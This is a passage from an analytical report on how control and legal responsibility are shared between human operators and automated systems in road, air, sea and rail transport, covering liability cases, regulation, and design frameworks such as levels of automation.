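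A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, and one did so after an April 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* ("Model S on Autopilot kills a bystander", 2026) that the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

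Tesla argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He therefore had authority over the car and was using it. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. The argument has some merit, but damages also give a company a reason to make its drivers pay attention. The $243 million award equals about $120 for each of the roughly two million cars that Tesla recalled in 2023 to strengthen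 their warnings.

Vasquez and McGee would both have had time to act if they had been watching, and so would the master of the Solong, whom a jury convicted of manslaughter. No court in these cases punished someone who had no time to act. But prosecutors tend to choose cases they expect to win, so harder ones may never reach court.

### Laws that make companies responsible

Some countries have changed the first step of Billings's argument by making someone other than the driver responsible when a car drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, creates the role of "user-in-charge" for the person in the driver's seat while the system is driving. This person cannot be guilty of an offence, such as dangerous driving, that arises from how the system drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator, which can fine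 it or withdraw its authorisation. France introduced a similar exemption for drivers in 2022, and its prosecutors can charge a manufacturer whose fault leads to death or injury.

Both laws make the person responsible again if they do not take over within the time the car allows. If that time is 10 seconds, the usual minimum under UN Regulation 157, a driver who takes 12 is legally responsible for two seconds in which the machine is still in control. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the slowest drivers needed more than 20 seconds even without an emergency. Inagaki and Sheridan's objection therefore applies here too, since the person becomes responsible when the time runs out, whether or not they were able to act. However, a court might excuse such a driver, and a car that is already slowing to a stop is unlikely to do much harm.

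Compensation is simpler, because a law can require someone to pay without deciding who was to blame. In Britain, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the car's keeper is liable even without being at fault. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

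The UN's rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to present evidence that their systems are safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes this as a "safety-case approach". The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but insisted in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators must keep responsibility and liability clear. Liability after a crash still depends on national law, even if the system has technical approval.

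### Do people keep the blame after losing control?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The Tempe case partly fits this description. Vasquez was at fault, but prosecutors charged only her, even though Uber had made her the last safeguard.

Public opinion may lean the same way. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. However, jurors hear far more evidence than the study's participants did, and the jury in Florida did hold Tesla partly responsible.

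Aviation has a longer record of prosecutions. AIN (2025) counts 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide between 1956 and 2009, or about one a year, and reports a steady increase in legal action outside the United States. The total includes controllers and maintenance staff, and many of the cases did not involve automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an Italian court even convicted two pilots after their deaths, over the 1987 crash of an airliner that had taken off from Milan in icy conditions.

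However, pilots who are formally responsible are not automatically convicted. *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (Choi, 2025) examined the law in the United States, Britain and South Korea. In the few cases available, courts considered technical defects, weather and air traffic control instructions as well as what the pilot did and intended. Pilots who broke the rules of the air often lost their licences without being criminally charged.

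Pilots may still find it hard to predict what a court will decide. In Choi's example, a pilot who departs from the rules for safety reasons could be prosecuted if a judge thinks the risk was too great. NJB's *Criminal Liability of Pilots*, a summary of the thesis, reports that more than 100 pilots surveyed broadly agreed on how to operate but disagreed about what the law meant. A pilot who must decide within seconds whether to override a machine has no time to resolve that uncertainty first.

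The worry about misplaced blame is strongest for operators who tried to pay attention. Drivers who reach for a phone choose to do so, and punishing them may deter others. But in the Volvo test-track study, some drivers who were watching the road still crashed because they trusted the car to act. Inagaki and Sheridan's point about time should therefore extend to attention, at least where the system's design predictably weakens it.

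### Can an accident leave nobody responsible?

The opposite worry is that nobody is held responsible, because the operator lacked control, the company followed the rules, and software can't be punished. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because state law allowed tickets only for human drivers. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation, which the company must report to the state's motor vehicle department.

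Criminal law is harder to adapt. Law & More's *Criminal liability for self-driving cars* points out that the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal liability to rest on law that people could have foreseen. A court therefore cannot extend an offence written for drivers to a programmer just because someone has died and punishment seems deserved. Parliament must have made the programmer's conduct an offence before the accident.

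Companies can also pay heavily without any individual being convicted. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX, but a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. This may be a fair result if many people each made a small mistake. It leaves bereaved families without a named culprit, but a company can correct a fault in every vehicle it has sold, and punishing one operator would not correct it.

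Aviation may need similar laws if aircraft begin to fly without pilots on board. New Law Journal's *Your captain is a robot* (2024) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has consulted on civil and criminal liability for such flights. The pilot-in-command's "final authority" would have to pass to a remote pilot or to the company operating the aircraft. A remote pilot supervising several aircraft could again be responsible for more than any one person can control.

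## Do operator quality and time explain the differences between domains?

We can test Inagaki's argument by describing real systems using only the operator's training and the time to respond, then checking whether these predict who has authority. If he is right, a machine should advise an operator who has both skill and time, and act for one who lacks either. The table lists one system for each combination.

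| Operator | Time | Situation | Prediction | What designers built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Much | Navigating in the open ocean | The officer commands and the machine advises | The officer commands, and an alarm calls someone else if the officer does not respond |
| Trained | Little | Flying a fighter close to the ground | The machine acts if the pilot does not | Auto-GCAS, which pulls up |
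| Untrained | Little | Driving towards stopped traffic | The machine acts if the driver does not | Automatic emergency braking |
| Untrained | Much | Sitting beside a pilot who has collapsed | Unclear | Emergency Autoland, which lands the aircraft after a passenger presses a button |

The first three systems fit Inagaki's two factors, operator quality and time. The fourth is harder to predict because Inagaki did not say how to weigh the factors when they conflict. The passenger may have 20 minutes or more, long enough for someone to explain what to do. In May 2022 a passenger with no pilot training landed a Cessna at Palm Beach, Florida, by following a controller's instructions over the radio. Garmin made the safer assumption that most passengers could not do this.

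The earlier margin calculation helps settle the fourth case, because it compares the time the operator needs, *H*, with the time left. For a trained pilot, *H* is the few minutes it takes to plan an approach, but for a passenger it includes learning to land, which student pilots usually need many hours of lessons to do alone. Operator quality and time therefore belong in the same comparison, since skill largely determines how much time is enough.

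These matches are weak evidence for the argument, because Inagaki had ships, fighters and cars in mind when he made it. The next table has some harder cases.

| Situation | Operator and time | Prediction | What designers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure just before V1 | Trained, a second or two | The computer decides | The pilot decides |
| TCAS instruction in cruise | Trained, usually enough time | The pilot flies the manoeuvre | On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies it |
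| Pilot pulls too hard in an emergency | Trained, little time | The computer prevents it | Airbus blocks the input, but Boeing only resists it |
| Level 2 car misses a hazard | Untrained, little time | The car copes by itself | The driver has to notice and take over |
| Train passes a red signal | Trained, little time | The train brakes | On many main lines, the train brakes |

Only the train fits this explanation completely. The level 2 car is not strong evidence against Inagaki, because his argument is about what designers should build, and the crash investigations suggest that level 2 requires too much of drivers. The three aircraft cases are a bigger problem. Airbus and Boeing even made opposite choices for pilots with the same training and the same time to respond, so something else must explain that difference.

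### Does the domain matter once the situation is known?

Comparing whole domains cannot easily show which factor matters, because the domains differ in several ways at once. In *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) reviewed 74 studies of people working with automation: 41 on roads, 21 on aviation, 9 on shipping and 3 on railways. They describe pilots and ships' officers as having more time to respond than drivers, continual training, colleagues beside them and little traffic nearby except around airports and ports. Car drivers usually have none of these advantages. Training and time might explain why cars act on their own more readily, but so might crew size or traffic.

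Comparing railways with aviation helps a little to separate the effects of operator quality and time. Like pilots, train drivers are rigorously trained, but they work alone and have less time to respond. Their trains' automatic braking therefore suggests that training is not enough to keep a human in command when time is short. Alternatively, regulators may accept automatic braking because a stopped train is usually safe.

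Differences within a domain are more informative than differences between domains, because fewer other conditions vary. The EU required automatic braking on heavy lorries years before it did so for cars, although lorry drivers have more training. This supports the idea that time to respond matters, though the damage a lorry can do may also be a reason. Autoland went first into light aircraft and business jets, whose pilots often have less training than an airline crew. But many of these pilots also fly alone, with nobody else on board who could land the aircraft.

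Time to respond varies widely within aviation. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, describes four nested control loops. The autopilot corrects speed or heading on a scale of about half a second, guidance takes about 15 seconds, navigation about a minute and air traffic management about ten minutes, roughly 1,200 times as long as the fastest loop. Machines do most of the half-second work on an airliner, while human controllers still make most of the ten-minute decisions. Inagaki's argument would predict this division, which occurs within a single domain.

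Operator quality varies in the same way. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite two experiments in which pilots responded well to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training, but badly to those that took an unexpected form. So the same pilot can be a high-quality operator for one event and a poor one for another on the same flight. Drivers can also improve with training. The review describes a simulator study of 28 experienced drivers. None of those who had practised with a collision warning system crashed, compared with 20% of those who had only read about it and 40% of those who knew nothing of it. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, so the differences amount to a few people.

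Once a designer knows the operator's quality, the time available to respond and the other conditions, knowing whether the vehicle is a car or a ship adds little. Domain still matters in practice because designers and regulators must decide many things before a particular situation arises. Licensing rules, traffic control and crew numbers usually apply to a whole class of vehicles. Operators may also find a machine easier to learn if its authority follows one consistent rule than if it changes from moment to moment.

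The domain also affects which lessons designers can borrow from other kinds of transport. Papadimitriou and colleagues judged that findings about over-reliance apply to every kind. They thought ships' crews and railway operators could plan emergency routes before departure, as pilots do, but that this would be less practical for drivers, who make many varied trips. Training in teamwork might help ships' crews, but not drivers, who have no team. These judgements are preliminary. The review counted a finding as transferable if two kinds of transport had produced similar results, or if researchers had studied it widely in one and saw no obvious obstacle to applying it in another. Most of the studies used simulators, and the review excluded military transport, so it provides no evidence on the fighter case.

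Harris and Harris (2004), in *Evaluating the transfer of technology between application domains*, treat intelligent cruise control as a version of the aircraft autopilot and argue that moving the idea into cars in its existing form may make driving less safe.

### False interventions and the machine's judgement

A short calculation shows what the two factors leave out. Let *h* be the chance that an operator who gets a warning fails to prevent the accident, and *m* the chance that an automatic system fails to prevent it. Let *n* be the number of false interventions for every real danger. If false warnings cost almost nothing, automatic action is better than a warning when:

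(h − m) × cost of an accident > n × cost of a false intervention

Operator quality and time affect only *h*. If *h* is 30%, *m* is 5% and *n* is 10, automatic action is worthwhile when a false intervention does less than 1/40 (0.25 ÷ 10) as much harm as an accident. If the operator fails only 15% of the time, the limit falls to 1/100. If the operator always fails, it rises only to about 1/11. With *h* back at 30%, reducing the false interventions from ten to one raises the limit from 1/40 to 1/4.

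When a skilled operator has enough time, *h* can therefore fall to *m* or below, which removes the case for automatic action. Automatic action may still be unjustified when an unskilled operator has no time, because the machine's mistakes may do more harm than the operator's. Inagaki's factors show where a machine might be needed, but whether it would help depends on the rest of the calculation.

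This explains two of the aircraft cases. Pilots have the skill and usually the time to fly TCAS manoeuvres themselves. The autopilot can still fly them because automating the response adds few false interventions, since pilots are already supposed to follow every instruction, including the unnecessary ones. Near V1, however, a computer that wrongly stopped the aircraft or wrongly kept it going could cause an accident as bad as the one it was meant to prevent.

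Airbus and Boeing seem to disagree about how harmful it is to block a pilot who has a good reason to exceed a limit. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris looked for evidence in about 20 years of accidents that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft. They classed nine as related to automation, six involving Airbus aircraft and three Boeing. Of the other 16, six involved Airbus aircraft and ten Boeing. They took this as tentative support for Boeing's approach, but noted that they had not adjusted for the number of aircraft or flights.

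The support is weaker than the split suggests. A split at least this unfavourable to Airbus would occur about one time in six even if the manufacturer made no difference. The three Boeing aircraft in the automation group were two 757s and a 767, which have conventional controls. None of the accidents involved a 777, which has Boeing's soft protection. Only one of the six Airbus entries, for a heavy landing at Bilbao in 2001, describes the aircraft's limits stopping the crew from doing what they wanted. Most of the others involved confusion over what the automation was doing, which can happen with either approach.

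Young and colleagues make a better argument about context. Anti-lock brakes only have to detect that a wheel is locking, and the right response is nearly always the same, so few people want to overrule them. A device that prevents a car from exceeding the speed limit must work in much more varied circumstances. Suppose a driver overtaking a lorry sees a car coming the other way. The lorry is doing 70 km/h, the limit is 80, and the driver needs to gain another 40 metres to get past. That takes 14 seconds at the limit but just under 5 at 100 km/h, ignoring acceleration time. After a bad decision to overtake, a fixed limiter could prevent the driver from getting past in time to avoid a crash.

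The driver could often brake and drop back instead, so limiting the car's speed would not always be wrong. The limiter's risk also has to be weighed against the crashes it would prevent, which could be up to 37% of those causing injury, according to research that Young and colleagues cite. The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but lets the driver override it with the accelerator. The override lets the driver accelerate out of danger but gives up some of the safety benefit.

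### Safe stops, traffic and other people

An automatic system does not have to handle every situation if it can bring the vehicle to a safe state. A car that can no longer detect the road can usually brake to a stop, which is dangerous on a motorway but much better than continuing. A ship can often slow down or anchor, unless it is drifting towards rocks. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so a system that replaces the pilot must be able to complete the flight. This helps explain why driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities while airliners still have two pilots, although cruise flight is in many ways easier to automate than city driving.

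Decisions near V1 are difficult to automate partly because the right response changes from stopping to flying within about a second. If an automated system cannot determine whether an engine is working properly, it has no single cautious response to fall back on.

Crowded surroundings leave less time to respond, which favours the machine, but they are also harder for the machine to interpret, which favours the human. Young and colleagues consider flying relatively simple to automate, because equations describe the aircraft's movement well and controllers manage its encounters with other aircraft. Drivers have to deal with pedestrians and other drivers who may do something unexpected. Hart adds in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* that aviation has been introducing automation for decades in these simpler surroundings and has still not removed the pilot. This is a useful warning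 to carmakers, but it does not prove that cars will need drivers for longer, because a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop.

On ships, the effect of automation varies between parts of a voyage. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that automation has let cargo ships and tankers sail with 8 to 12 people, compared with 30 to 40 about four decades earlier. Automation helps the crew most in the open ocean, where the work was already easy, and leaves fewer people to do the hard work in port. A designer who considered only the average officer and the average time available would miss this effect.

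A second person can make up for an operator's failure if there is time to involve them. The watch alarm on a ship depends on this, and so did the passenger in Florida. Airliners have gradually lost such help. According to Boy, long-distance flights carried five flight crew until the 1950s, when airlines removed the radio operator. The navigator went in the 1970s and the flight engineer in the 1980s, as new equipment took over their work. TCAS then moved some authority from controllers on the ground to a machine on board. Each step left fewer people who could notice a mistake, so reliable equipment became more important.

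### Certification and economics

Aviation regulators demand much stronger evidence for some systems than for others. A failure that could destroy an airliner should normally occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The target is often less strict for a system that only advises the pilot, because the pilot can ignore a wrong message. This gives aircraft manufacturers a reason to leave the final decision to the crew even when the crew has little time. In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval.

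Carmakers also have different reasons for automating. Banks, Plant and Stanton point out in *Driving aviation forward; Contrasting driving automation and aviation automation* that Europe's five-star crash ratings encouraged manufacturers to fit more safety systems than the law required. Manufacturers later marketed automation as a way to make driving more pleasant and free up time. British drivers spend about 235 hours a year at the wheel, so even partial relief is worth paying for. An airline pilot is at work either way, so an airline saves little by making the cruise more relaxing unless it can also employ fewer pilots.

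These motives explain level 2 cars better than Inagaki's factors do. Carmakers sell level 2 as a convenience and do not have to show that the car can cope without a driver. They have in effect given amateur drivers a supervisory job that airlines give to pairs of trained pilots. Banks and colleagues note that the US aviation authority defines the duties of the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors, but nobody has formally defined the driver's role in an automated car.

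### Are levels of automation a useful design tool?

Many researchers think it is wrong to design automation by choosing how much authority to give the machine on a scale, which is how this report has framed the question so far. Their criticism was first aimed at lists of what people and machines each do better, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues popularised in 1951. Designers used these lists to divide a job between person and machine. Levels of automation refine the idea by allowing the two to share a function in different proportions.

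Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that neither approach can work, because automation changes the job instead of just removing part of it. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".)

In Lee and Seppelt's example from ships, officers who plotted positions on paper charts also checked one another's work, shared their doubts and taught junior colleagues. When an electronic chart does the plotting, the checking and teaching can disappear too, although nobody would have listed them as functions of the chart. They add that any list of functions is somewhat arbitrary. If designers automate the easy functions one by one, the operator is left with a disconnected set of tasks that were too hard to automate.

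Other critics object to the levels themselves. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a paper by the engineer David Kaber that sets out several complaints, including that designers should never use some of the levels and that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning stress the shortage of data. Methods for dividing work assumed that designers would have detailed data on how people would perform under each new design's conditions, but a 1985 review, more than 30 years after Fitts's list, still found them hard to apply.

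Defenders of levels of automation can answer that a scale was never meant to be sufficient on its own. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when, and allows it to change as needs change. Levels have also produced a testable prediction. The meta-analysis of 18 studies mentioned earlier found that more automation helped in routine conditions but left operators less able to recover from a failure. A regulator deciding whether a car may brake without its driver's consent also needs a more specific question than how the car and driver can work together.

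Both sides have a point, because describing a system and choosing one are different tasks. A scale can show who acts if the human does nothing, which is essential for deciding whether the human is in command, but it cannot show whether the design is safe. Auto-GCAS and MCAS both act without approval, but Auto-GCAS relies on a detailed terrain map and MCAS relied on a single sensor, a difference that a level number does not show. For many purposes, Billings's simpler distinction may be enough. Lee and Seppelt explain that he separated "management by consent", where the machine acts only if the operator agrees, from "management by exception", where it acts on its own.

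Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would avoid the middle levels. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a human should keep control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability. They argue that people come to rely on a machine that almost always works, lose practice, and are then unprepared when it fails. Until full automation is ready, they would use the car's sensors to give the driver better information, such as how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing.

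The evidence on level 2 and level 3 cars gives this principle some support, but the principle has two difficulties. Waiting for perfect automation could lead to avoidable deaths. Young and Stanton acknowledge a model in which cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Giving the driver information is also less effective than automatic action in some emergencies, since US cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead much less often than cars with only a warning.

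The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a task. Young and Stanton accept stability control because it takes over a small part of driving completely. Emergency braking could be accepted for the same reason, or rejected because it automates only part of avoiding a collision. Whether a system satisfies the principle therefore depends on how the designer divides up the work, and critics of levels of automation consider such divisions arbitrary.

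### Choosing authority from a model of the operator

Newer methods start from a model of what the operator may do. A simple version compares a diagram of the states the machine can enter with a diagram of the states the operator believes it can enter. Lee and Seppelt illustrate this with adaptive cruise control, which can be off, on standby, holding a set speed or following another vehicle. If the driver's diagram lacks a state the machine can enter, the method predicts that this state will surprise the driver. The designer can then change the display or the training before anyone drives the car.

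Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, go further and use a model to test how much authority the machine needs. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control something physical.) Their method has four main steps:

1. A computer simulation of human thinking, called ACT-R, plays the part of the driver. It perceives, decides and acts in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.
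2. A learning algorithm repeatedly tests the simulated driver and builds a simpler model with a limited number of states.
3. Software treats the driving situation as a game between the automation and the driver. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does.
4. If no such strategy exists, the designers either make the driver model more detailed or give the automation more actions to choose from.

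Each level of automation is then a set of permitted actions. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 3 seconds from a stopped vehicle, and someone has to start braking within 1 second. Suppose the driver model includes a distracted state in which the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning. A car that can only warn the driver has no safe strategy. If the designer also permits the car to brake, and it needs 0.3 seconds to start braking, it can warn the driver, wait up to 0.7 seconds and then brake. The designer could use the method to find both the authority the car needs and how long it can leave the driver in control.

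This method combines operator quality and time in one calculation, but it requires a guarantee, so it ignores how likely each behaviour is. If the model includes one very slow response, warnings fail the test even if that response is extremely rare. The designer must also list unnecessary braking among the outcomes to avoid, or the method will tend to favour giving the machine more authority.

The guarantee also applies only to drivers who behave like the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the full ACT-R simulation and using any failures to improve the simpler model, but they had not yet applied this repeated refinement in their driving example. Even if a strategy passed, a real driver may do something the simulation never produced.
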